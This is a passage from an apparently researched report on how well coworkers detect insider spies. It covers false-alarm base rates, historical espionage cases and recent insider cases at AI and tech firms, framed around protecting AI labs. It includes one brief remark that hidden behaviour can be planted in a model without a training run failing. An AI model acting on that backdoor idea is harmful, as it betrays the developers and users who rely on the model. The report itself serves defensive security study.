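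Missing information biases the figures in the other direction, because governments keep some details of espionage cases secret and journalists don't record every odd remark in an office. We don't know how large either error is, so the 39% for theft and the 80% for sabotage are best treated as rough descriptions of the insiders who were caught.

### How many innocent people show the same signs

None of these studies counted how many innocent colleagues showed the same signs, so they offer an estimate of the hit rate but no false alarm rate. A security office needs both, and even a perfect record of every guilty insider would provide only the hit rate.

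Take the same 1,000 people with access as before, two of whom are untrustworthy, and suppose that 80% of untrustworthy people show at least one warning sign. The value of that fact depends on everyone else:

| Share of innocent people who show a sign | Innocent people who show a sign | Chance that a person who shows a sign is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 798 | 0.2% |
| 40% | 399 | 0.4% |
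| 10% | 100 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 10 | 13.8% |

In the first row the signs are useless, because a person who shows one is no more likely to be untrustworthy than anyone else, while in the last row they would justify a serious inquiry. "80% showed warning signs" is true in both rows, so you can't tell from that figure alone whether the signs are useful.

The longer a list of signs is, the more likely an innocent person is to show at least one. Suppose a list has ten signs and 5% of innocent people show each one. If the signs are independent, 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of innocent people show at least one. The real share would be somewhat lower, because the same people tend to show several signs. But lateness, arguments and poor work are common enough that, over a few years, a large part of any office would probably show at least one sign.

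Researchers could measure the false alarm rate by matching each insider with several innocent coworkers of similar job and length of service, then having people code everyone's records without knowing who was guilty. This would be harder than studying court cases because innocent engineers have no public case files.

Until someone does this, it makes sense to give more weight to signs that innocent people rarely show. Nine of the 83 people in the defense study (11%) told a colleague what they were doing. If one innocent person in 1,000 ever says something that a colleague could mistake for such an admission, about 18% of the people reported for it would be untrustworthy. That is a higher share than in any row of the table, but the hit rate is far lower, so a lab relying on this sign alone would miss about nine insiders in ten.

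## Spies whom colleagues trusted, suspected or reported

The studies above count how often someone noticed a warning sign, but they leave out most of what colleagues thought and did about it. Five famous cases add some of that detail. They are an even more biased sample than the studies' cases, because spies usually become famous by doing great damage over many years, which a colleague's early report might have prevented. The cases can therefore help explain how colleagues come to miss or ignore a spy, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

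### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain in 1933. In 1941 Rudolf Peierls, who was working on the British atomic bomb project, hired him at the University of Birmingham and took him in as a lodger. Fuchs contacted Soviet intelligence within months. In 1944 he joined Hans Bethe's theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the first atomic bombs.

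Klaus Fuchs's colleagues at Los Alamos knew him about as well as colleagues can know anyone. They worked long hours on the same problems and lived in the same fenced town. Some had him babysit their children, and he lent his car to Richard Feynman, who used it to visit his dying wife. They found Fuchs quiet, kind and hard-working, and they trusted him. None of them is known to have reported him.

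A few people in Britain knew about his politics, including officials at MI5, the security service, who cleared him anyway. Left-wing views were common among refugees from the Nazis, and the Soviet Union was by then an ally, so treating such views as a warning sign would have cast suspicion on many innocent people too.

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb before its first test in July 1945. He later ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research center, and kept passing secrets until 1949, about eight years after he began. That year, American codebreakers decrypted wartime Soviet messages that pointed to him. He confessed in January 1950 and said he had kept his friendships and his spying in separate compartments of his mind. If that is true, his friends were right to think him kind, but they couldn't have judged from his kindness whether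 he would pass on secrets.

### A. Q. Khan

In 1972 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan joined FDO, an engineering consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO worked on centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium. The centrifuges can produce fuel for power stations or, if run for longer, material for bombs.

Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, was a friend of Khan's and called him "a really nice man" in an interview quoted in Worthy News' *Dutch Nuclear Whistleblower Suddenly Dies At 76*. But according to a document published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications service, Veerman also said that in mid-1975 Khan asked him to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. His suspicions grew when Khan went to Pakistan on holiday at the end of that year and didn't come back. Veerman said that he reported his concerns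 and that the company did nothing.

Veerman bore most of the consequences. *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the Dutch socialist party SP, reports that the authorities held him in an Amsterdam prison and interrogated him for three days. He had letters that supported his story, and said he was told to burn them. He was dismissed in 1978. In 2020, the Dutch Whistleblowers Authority judged that whistleblowing was the likely reason, according to Modern Diplomacy's *The man who saved the world from Pakistan* (2021).

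A quicker response to Veerman might not have stopped Khan, because the Dutch government seems to have already suspected him. Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch to leave Khan free so the agency could watch him.

Khan had offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974, so he probably spied at FDO for a year or two. The public learned of it in 1979 from the German broadcaster ZDF. According to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, the official Dutch inquiry said it could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken secret data. But a Dutch radio investigation described by Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) found that he had taken far more advanced designs than the government admitted, and that ministers had kept this from parliament since 1979. Centrifuges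 based on those designs were later found in Iran and Libya.

### Ana Montes

Ana Montes agreed to work for Cuba in late 1984. In September 1985 she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which analyzes foreign armed forces for the Pentagon, and she spied there for 16 years. According to the DoD Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate the Espionage* (2005), she gave her colleagues little to notice. She memorized what she read and wrote it down later instead of carrying documents out of the building. She lived modestly, rarely left her desk and avoided office parties.

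Her coworkers thought her cold, and some nicknamed her "la otra", Spanish for "the other". But her supervisors gave her difficult assignments and top ratings, and five coworkers and supervisors spoke well of her to security investigators in 1991. Many colleagues knew that she disliked US policy on Nicaragua and Cuba, but apparently none thought her views extreme enough to worry about.

Early in her career, an official had already suggested that her views made her disloyal, and an investigator questioned her about her loyalty in 1986. She replied that a citizen had the right to criticize the government. Afterwards she was much more careful about what she said at work, so the interview mainly made her harder to detect.

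In February 1996 the Cuban air force shot down two small planes belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group based in Florida. The day before, Montes had arranged a meeting between US officials and an American think tank that had sent a delegation to Cuba. Soon after the attack, a think tank representative told the press that the US government shared the blame. One of Montes's coworkers suspected that Cuban intelligence had planned these events to sway American opinion and that Montes had helped. He had also heard secondhand that she left the Pentagon early during the crisis after a phone call that visibly upset her. He reported his concerns to the DIA in April.

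The coworker was right about Montes, but his evidence was a coincidence, her known opinions and office gossip. The DIA didn't interview her until November. She was tense at first, then relaxed when she realized the questions were only about the shootdown. Other officials confirmed her account, and the investigator could not substantiate the coworker's report. A routine review of her clearance that winter found nothing of concern, and over the next few years she gained access to more secret programs.

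By 1998 the FBI was hunting for a Cuban agent whose name it didn't know, and thought the person probably worked at the CIA. In the public version of the inspector general's review, the passages on how the search led to Montes are redacted. Scott Carmichael, the DIA investigator who had interviewed her in 1996, has since said he thought of her in 2000, when he heard what the FBI knew about its suspect. If his account is right, the coworker's report did help to catch her, but only once investigators had other evidence to compare it with. One defense counterintelligence official told the inspector general that "the only reason we caught her is because we got lucky". The FBI arrested her in September 2001, more than five years after the report.

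### Aldrich Ames

Aldrich Ames gave his colleagues much more to notice. He worked in the CIA division that ran operations against the Soviet Union, and in April 1985 he offered secrets to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, for $50,000. Over almost nine years he received about $2.5 million and betrayed nearly every Soviet agent he knew of. The Soviet authorities executed ten of them.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) describes at length what Ames's colleagues saw. One supervisor recalled that he was drunk about three times a week when he worked in Rome from 1986 to 1989. A colleague called his spending "blatantly excessive" and said that everyone talked about it. Another knew that his household's phone bills came to $5,000 a month. A subordinate suspected that he wasn't reporting all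 his meetings with a Soviet official and confirmed it by searching the office database, but she didn't tell any senior manager.

Ames explained his money by letting colleagues believe that his wife, Rosario, came from a rich Colombian family. When the security officer in Rome raised his drinking and spending with the senior CIA officer there, this story seems to have settled the matter. By Ames's later account, his drinking didn't set him apart either, because others in the CIA's clandestine service had much more serious problems.

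In November 1989 a CIA employee who knew Ames and his wife, Rosario, well finally told the agency's counterintelligence center that he seemed to be living beyond his means. Ames had little money when he left for Rome but now owned an expensive house. The employee knew that Rosario's family wasn't wealthy, and also that Ames had known about the agents whom the CIA lost in 1985 and 1986. The report was unusually good because it described a change in his finances, undermined the innocent explanation that the money came from Rosario's family, and gave investigators something they could check.

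One investigator found that Ames had paid $540,000 for the house. He could find no record of a mortgage, and the Treasury Department identified three large cash transactions. In January 1990 the investigator left for a two-month training course, and nobody took over. When he came back, his superiors gave him other leads to follow. He did not ask for a new background check and a polygraph test until that December.

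In interviews for the background check, several colleagues talked about Ames's money. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy. He then took it back because Ames didn't fit the profile, but he still didn't trust him. The security officer who read the results saw no sign of espionage. Ames passed the polygraph on a second attempt, and the examiners hadn't seen the interviews. An officer in Bogotá then reported, on very limited information, that Rosario's family was well off. In the fall of 1991 the investigators put the inquiry on hold.

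By then a joint CIA and FBI team had listed 198 CIA employees who had had access to the lost cases, and picked out 29 for closer attention. The CIA members knew many of these people and relied partly on what one called "some kind of vibes about them". Ames was on the shortlist. If he was the only spy among the 198, the team had also shortlisted 28 of the 197 innocent employees, a false alarm rate of 14%. A random person on the shortlist then had a 3.4% chance of being the spy, compared with 0.5% for a random person on the full list. That is a real improvement, but several members of the team suspected other people more than Ames.

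In 1992 the team obtained Ames's bank records and found that many deposits closely followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The FBI arrested him in February 1994, more than four years after the report.

The CIA's slowness looks less foolish given that other suspicions proved wrong. In 1988 an employee had made a very similar report about another officer in the same division, who was spending far more than his or her salary. The inquiry took about a year of the same investigator's time and found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. The CIA still removed the officer from sensitive operations. That year, while looking for a possible spy in another office, the investigator reviewed 90 employees and came up with ten suspects, but complained that there were "so many problem personalities" that nobody stood out. These cases suggest that many of Ames's innocent colleagues showed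 the same signs, though they don't provide a measured false alarm rate.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen became an FBI agent in 1976 and began selling secrets to Soviet military intelligence three years later. He stopped and restarted twice before his arrest in February 2001. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), he did more damage than any other spy in the bureau's history.

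Robert Hanssen's coworkers saw a husband and father of six who went to mass every day and hated Communism. He didn't drink heavily, gamble or flaunt money, and his private life seemed to them completely inconsistent with spying. They also saw him repeatedly mishandle secrets. In the late 1980s he revealed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was interviewing. His colleagues didn't suspect that he was selling secrets, but they concluded that he couldn't be trusted with the most sensitive material and tried informally to keep it from him. A supervisor heard about the breach but made no record of it, and Hanssen kept most of his access.

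Hanssen's family knew more. In 1981 his wife, Bonnie, caught him in the basement with a message from his Soviet contacts. He played down what he had done, then stopped spying for four years. In August 1990 her brother Mark Wauck, also an FBI agent, heard that she had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser. Wauck reported this and other suspicious incidents to a supervisor in Chicago.

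Wauck and his supervisor remember the conversation very differently, but the inspector general concluded that Wauck said enough to justify some follow-up. The supervisor dismissed the information, partly because no FBI policy required him to pass it on. The bureau also had no central office to collect such information. Hanssen continued spying until the end of 1991 and began again in 1999.

In the 1990s the FBI searched hard for a spy who turned out to be Hanssen, but it was convinced that the spy worked at the CIA. It settled on an innocent CIA officer who sometimes behaved suspiciously, and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated him as a spy. During the search, the FBI never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

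Meanwhile, Hanssen was searching the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to find out whether anyone suspected him. The inspector general concluded that an audit of those searches would have flagged him for investigation, but the FBI rarely did such audits. In late 2000, more than ten years after Wauck's warning, a Russian source gave the bureau information that identified him.

### Comparing the cases

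| Spy | What people close to the spy knew | What they did | How long the spying lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs | His character and, for some, his politics | Trusted him | About 8 years | Decrypted Soviet messages |
| Khan | He wanted secret drawings photographed at home | Veerman reported him | Probably 1 to 2 years | His departure, then a German broadcast |
| Montes | Her political views and a suspicious coincidence | A coworker reported her | Over 16 years | An FBI search for a Cuban agent |
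| Ames | Unexplained wealth, drinking, unreported meetings | Many gossiped and one reported him | Almost 9 years | Bank records |
| Hanssen | Security breaches and, in his family, unexplained cash | Colleagues limited his access; a relative reported him | 21 years, with long gaps | A Russian source |

Someone reported the spy in four of the five cases, but none of the reports led promptly to an arrest. That proportion means little in such a biased sample. Still, the cases show that a correct warning from someone close to the spy can fail, even inside agencies whose job is to catch spies.

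Familiarity helped most when it gave someone a fact that an outsider would not have had. Veerman learned about the drawings because Khan trusted him enough to ask for help. Ames's acquaintance knew that the in-laws weren't rich, while an officer sent to Colombia to find out wrongly concluded that they were. Wauck heard about the cash through his sister's family. Montes kept her distance from everyone at work, so her colleagues didn't learn facts of this kind about her.

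Some spies also escaped suspicion because colleagues knew them well or simply because they belonged to the organization. Fuchs's friends took his kindness as evidence of loyalty, and Hanssen's coworkers took his religion the same way. The Senate committee found that the CIA's clandestine service treated any officer who had passed its training and tests as a "member of the club" and did not question the officer's fitness after that. The FBI was similarly reluctant to look for a spy among its own staff.

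The reports varied widely in quality. Veerman could describe a specific request, and Ames's acquaintance could point to a house and a family. Wauck knew of unexplained cash, which was worth asking about but might have had an innocent explanation. Montes's coworker had little more than a theory. Better evidence didn't reliably get a better response, since Veerman probably had the strongest evidence and he was the one who went to prison. Even weak evidence can be worth keeping. When the FBI's search reached the DIA, the agency had a record of the 1996 interview, but the FBI had no file where its investigators might have found Wauck's warning.

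Fuchs and Khan are the closest matches to an insider at an AI lab. Both worked among technical experts from many countries who shared difficult problems and judged one another mainly by their work. Their jobs required broad access, so an interest in secret designs looked like ordinary diligence. Ames, Hanssen and Montes, by contrast, worked for intelligence agencies that were supposed to investigate their staff routinely.

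The CIA and FBI also had a warning that an AI lab would not get. When their Soviet agents began to disappear in 1985, both agencies knew something was wrong, and the CIA eventually went back to the report about Ames because it was looking for an explanation. Spies at Los Alamos and FDO took only copies, as a thief of model weights would, so nothing went missing that might have made a physicist or an engineer reconsider whether to trust a friend.

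## Insider cases at AI and technology companies

Few insider cases at AI companies are publicly known, and none of the cases below involves a confirmed theft of model weights. They involve chip designs, research files, a hidden recorder and interference with training. Two more come from other technology firms, where insiders gave user data to a foreign government or sold hacking tools. Some of these people have pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Others face a lawsuit or criminal charge that no court has decided, so the claims against them are still allegations.

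### Interference with training at ByteDance

The closest case to training sabotage occurred at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. In November, it sued him in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The company said he denied responsibility.

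The intern worked in a team that developed technology for ByteDance's commercial products, and he allegedly had enough access to disrupt his colleagues' experiments. The Chinese press reported that the interference lasted about two months and that he was angry about how the team allocated computing resources. According to online rumors, it affected 8,000 chips and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures greatly exaggerated and said its commercial models were not affected.

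People who seemed to know the team alleged in an anonymous open letter on the code-sharing site GitHub that the intern had joined the meetings where colleagues tried to work out why their experiments kept failing, and had used what he heard there to avoid being caught. If so, his colleagues had noticed the damage but still trusted him. Training runs often fail because of bugs or faulty hardware, so a failed run gives engineers little reason to suspect each other.

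This was also the easier kind of sabotage to notice, since planting hidden behavior in a model need not make any training run fail.

In December 2024, a paper with the intern as first author, based partly on work at ByteDance, won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Colleagues who judged him by his research would have had good reason to want him on the team.

### Linwei Ding at Google

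Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he helped develop the software for Google's AI data centers and had access to confidential information about their hardware, their software and the models they supported. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that his lawyers argued more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files he took. If so, he may not have needed a special position to get them.

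In May 2022, Ding began uploading files to a personal account and had a video call with the chairman of a Beijing startup that was looking for a chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China while still working for Google. By December 2023 he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages, according to an account of his trial in the magazine The Wire China.

His coworkers could have noticed that he was away a lot. According to the indictment, he was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023, though it isn't clear what his team knew about that trip. When he went back in late 2023 to raise money, he gave his badge to an intern and asked her to scan it now and then so that he would seem to be at the office in California.

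The intern therefore knew that Ding was deceiving Google about where he was. She testified that he hadn't told her he was raising money for a startup, and that it was not uncommon for employees to scan badges for each other after Google began requiring them to return to the office. Many people who did this presumably just wanted to work from home. If she had reported him, the security team would have learned that he was breaking an attendance rule, which by itself was weak evidence of theft. But the team could easily have checked where he was, and would have learned that he was in China.

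Google's security team nearly caught Ding in another way. In early December 2023, it noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the team worried he might be planning to leave and hire colleagues away. An investigator interviewed him by video on December 8, when it was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China, and noticed that he was in a dark room and looked disheveled. Ding said he had no other job and wasn't looking for one. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential files from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case.

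Someone had scanned Ding's badge at the California office that same day, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). The investigator thought Ding was not in the office, and his laptop's connection could have shown that he was in China, but nobody compared this information with the badge record in time.

An outsider exposed Ding in late December by telling Google that he had presented his startup to investors in Beijing a month earlier. The person's identity isn't public. Google's security team cut off his access within about an hour and then found the uploads in its logs. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, about 19 months after his first upload and the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

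Google had recorded enough evidence to catch Ding much sooner. But its software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day, and he had copied the documents in a way that made them harder for the software to recognize. Even if such software wrongly flagged only one event in 100,000, staff would have to examine 60 false alarms a day, whereas the tip gave them a single person to look up.

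A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand. Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

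Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the alleged trade secrets to anyone. In the August ruling, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding had also advertised his connection with Google to a room full of investors. He still lasted 19 months at a company with Google's resources, and a more careful thief would presumably last longer.

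### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2024. According to xAI's complaint, as described by Dataconomy, he played a key role in developing and training its chatbot, Grok, and had broad access to the company's confidential information.

xAI alleges that Li copied trade secrets to his own devices on July 25, 2025, and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. It says it discovered the copying on August 11 during a routine review of security logs, as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reports. That was 17 days after the alleged theft and two weeks after Li resigned. The review worked in the sense that it found the copying without a tip, but 17 days would be far too slow to stop a thief who had taken model weights.

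The people around Li seem to have expected him to stay. xAI had helped him sell millions of dollars' worth of company stock because, it said, it valued his contributions and wanted to keep him. The second payment arrived on the day of the alleged copying. Many employees sell stock when they can, and many change jobs, though a sale just before a resignation can look suspicious afterwards.

According to PPC Land, xAI also says Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document during meetings in August 2025, with his criminal defense lawyer present. The admission would be strong evidence if a court accepts xAI's account, but so far it is one side's claim in a civil suit.

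xAI separately sued OpenAI and lost. A federal judge dismissed that suit in February 2026 and dismissed an amended version on June 15. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), the judge ruled that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* adds that she regarded questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and didn't settle whether Li took the files.

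### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors have charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. His LinkedIn profile, cited in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026), shows that he joined OpenAI in 2025 and had previously worked at Meta.

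OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the listening device and where it came from, and that an employee had planted it a few days earlier. It then reported him to the FBI. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security footage showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. The company added a camera inside, which allegedly recorded him entering and checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him.

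Some of what prosecutors describe was visible to anyone nearby. Alfozan allegedly was repeatedly near a room he wasn't allowed to use, and left a bag with a second recorder in another room. But engineers routinely walk past meeting rooms, and few would know who was allowed into each one. None of the public accounts mentions a colleague who reported him. It also isn't clear whether an employee, a cleaner or a security officer found the first device.

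OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. A recorder would have been useless for stealing weights, but it could have captured research ideas, plans and the names of people with important access.

It is also unclear whom he was recording for, if he was. Prosecutors said that Alfozan was arrested three days before he planned to fly to Riyadh with his family on a one-way ticket, and that the Saudi government had booked the flights. The judge first kept him in jail as a flight risk, but on November 24 granted him release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," the judge said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

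Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. Alfozan has not been tried, and the charge covers only the recording.

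Three long-term friends of the engineer guaranteed $500,000, half of his bond, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Risking that much money on their opinion of him is a much stronger commitment than speaking well of him to an investigator, but it doesn't show whether he is guilty.

### Outside approaches at Twitter and Nvidia

A foreign government recruited an employee at Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo managed the company's media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer. Prosecutors alleged that, between November 2014 and May 2015, Saudi officials and a go-between persuaded both men to look up private information about users, some of whom had criticized the Saudi royal family. The men allegedly received cash, a luxury watch and other benefits, according to the Justice Department's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi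 National Charged In Plot*.

Colleagues would have found it hard to judge Abouammo's contacts, because dealing with prominent people in the region was part of his job. Alzabarah, an engineer, had less reason to look at users' personal details. Prosecutors said he looked up thousands of accounts in 2015, which should have stood out to anyone reading the access records.

The first warning reportedly came from outside the company. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had told Twitter in late 2015 that the Saudis were cultivating Alzabarah. Managers confronted him that December. He left the United States the next day and sent his resignation on the way.

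When OpenAI found the recorder, by contrast, it called the FBI and put a camera in the room, and the suspect was still in the country when agents came for him. Twitter stopped Alzabarah's access quickly, but in doing so alerted him before the authorities could arrest him.

In 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, and acquitted him on five others, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to consider whether prosecutors had tried one of the six counts, falsifying records, in the wrong place. Alzabarah has never stood trial, so the claims about him remain allegations.

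Recruiters can also approach someone through their private life. News reports in November 2026 alleged that the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia was approached this way, but the allegation is unproven. Coworkers would rarely see such an approach, and companies may not get much outside help either. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that some executives find military investigators' assistance one-sided.

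### Peter Williams at Trenchant

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defense contractor L3Harris. Trenchant makes exploits, tools that use software flaws to break into devices, and sells them to the US government and close allies. Like model weights, exploits are files that a buyer can use as soon as a copy arrives.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. From 2022 to 2025, he took at least eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The broker promised him millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

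Trenchant learned in October 2024 that one of its products had reached a broker who shouldn't have had it. The company opened an inquiry, which prosecutors say Williams oversaw. Any employee who suspected him would have had to report him to an investigation he controlled. The FBI eventually identified him, and he confessed when agents confronted him in the summer of 2025.

Trenchant seems to have blamed an innocent employee. A former developer there told TechCrunch in 2025 that the company had fired him on suspicion of leaking tools he had never been able to access. Before the sentencing, prosecutors told the court that Williams had stood by while the company blamed another employee for what Williams had done. They did not name the employee, who may or may not be the developer who spoke to TechCrunch.

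The inquiry at Trenchant cast suspicion on the wrong person and missed the real thief. This is worse than no suspicion at all, because managers who think they have found the culprit have less reason to keep looking. AI companies face the same problem if a senior person with access to the weights also oversees the security team.

### Who detected what

| Case | Status | How long before discovery | What coworkers saw or did | What exposed it |
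|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance intern | Civil suit; allegations | Reportedly about 2 months | Saw experiments fail | An internal investigation |
| Ding, Google | Convicted of stealing trade secrets; appealing | About 19 months | An intern scanned his badge | An outsider's tip, then logs |
| Li, xAI | Civil suit; allegations | 17 days | Nothing publicly known | A routine log review |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Charged; not yet tried | A few days | Nothing publicly known | Discovery of the device, then cameras and AI models |
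| Abouammo and Alzabarah, Twitter | Abouammo convicted; Alzabarah charged and abroad | Months | Nothing publicly known | Reportedly a warning from intelligence officials |
| Williams, Trenchant | Pleaded guilty | About 3 years | The company blamed someone else | A leaked product, then the FBI |

There is no public evidence that a colleague's suspicion of the insider set off the investigation in any of the six cases, but six cases are far too few to show that colleagues are useless at detecting insiders. If colleagues exposed 30% of insiders at technology companies, the chance that a random sample of six cases would include none that colleagues exposed would be 0.7^6, or about 12%. If they exposed 39%, the chance would still be about 5%.

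These six cases aren't a random sample either. As with the famous spies, thefts that a colleague's early warning prevented are probably missing. Companies and prosecutors also prefer to go to court with evidence they can show a judge, such as logs and camera footage, so public cases probably make technical evidence look more important, and colleagues less important, than they are.

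## Why suspicions go unreported and reports go unanswered

A colleague's suspicion can stop an insider only if the colleague notices something odd, decides that it may be a security matter, and tells someone who can act, and that person then acts. In the Khan and Montes cases, colleagues reported their suspicions, but the response failed.

Suppose the chances of the four steps are 60%, 50%, 40% and 50%, each given that the step before it has happened. Out of 100 insiders, colleagues notice something about 60, take it seriously in 30 cases and report 12, and the organization acts on 6. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how moderate losses multiply:

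**0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06**

Fixing one step helps less than you might expect. Even if colleagues reported every suspicion they took seriously, the organization would act on only 15% of insiders. To act on more than 40%, it would need about an 80% chance of success at each of the four steps.

A report is more likely when an insider has several colleagues. If three people each have a 12% chance of noticing, worrying about and reporting the same insider, and they act independently, the chance of at least one report is 32%. In practice, each may assume that one of the others has already said something.

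### Seeing a breach and explaining it away

Jerry Whitworth, a US Navy communications specialist, belonged to a spy ring that sold secrets to the Soviet Union. His colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his locker, and knew he took such material home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, and none of them reported him before his arrest. An engineer who copies a model to an unapproved machine "to finish an experiment" could easily get the same benefit of the doubt.

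Whitworth's story comes from a PERSEREC study, *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern* (Wood and Marshall-Mies, 2003), which also describes a successful report by a coworker. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst, spied for Israel. His supervisor had caught him lying, noticed that his work was late, and knew that he requested so many top secret documents that the clerk who logged them was struggling. The supervisor thought Pollard was a bad employee and wanted to get rid of him, but didn't suspect a security problem. Then a coworker reported seeing Pollard leave late on a Friday afternoon with a package of top secret material and get into a car with his wife. Investigators confirmed that he was regularly removing large quantities of documents.

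The supervisor had known more about Pollard than the coworker did, but the coworker had seen an act with few innocent explanations.

### What coworkers report

US rules required people with security clearances to report 13 categories of behavior by their colleagues, including security violations and foreign influence but also drinking, debt, sexual behavior and emotional disorders. To find out how the rules worked, Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and other managers at 20 federal agencies. They also held six focus groups with 20 supervisors and 19 other employees at two military bases and an intelligence agency.

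The managers agreed that coworkers very rarely reported anyone. Focus group participants said they would report clear threats to security but mostly wouldn't report personal troubles. Supervisors preferred to deal with a drinking problem or a failing marriage themselves. One guessed that for every alcohol or emotional problem reported, 100 go unreported.

People may not do what they say in a focus group, and security staff had invited the participants, who may have been unusually conscientious. No agency kept figures on how well its reporting channels worked. But older studies that Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize also suggest that coworkers provide little information. In 864 cases where the government revoked a clearance, coworkers had supplied about 1% or less of the damaging information, compared with 13% from supervisors in the military and 4% to 5% from supervisors of civilians and contractors.

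Coworkers weren't much more forthcoming when an investigator asked them directly. A review of 4,721 routine reinvestigations at four agencies found that coworkers gave relevant information in 1% to 3% of the cases where investigators interviewed them. Supervisors did so in 2% to 5%, and ex-spouses in 16% to 29%. Most of the coworkers may have had nothing to report, since most people with clearances aren't in trouble. Investigators also interviewed few ex-spouses, and some of them presumably had a grudge.

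A 1992 survey of federal employees by Erdreich, Parks and Amador is more useful, because it asked people what they had seen as well as what they had reported. Of the 13,432 who replied, these numbers had seen four kinds of misconduct in the previous year:

| What the employee saw | Number who saw it | Share of them who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone exploiting a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
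| Someone stealing government property | 140 | 37% |
| Someone stealing government money | 47 | 53% |
| Someone taking bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

People reported bribery about twice as often as misuse of a position, which fits what the focus groups said. But the bribery figure comes from only 23 people, and bribery is more serious and easier to recognize. The 40% in the example above is near the bottom of this range and well below the 72% that Jaros and colleagues found for convicted insiders, a figure that is probably too high.

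### Why people keep quiet

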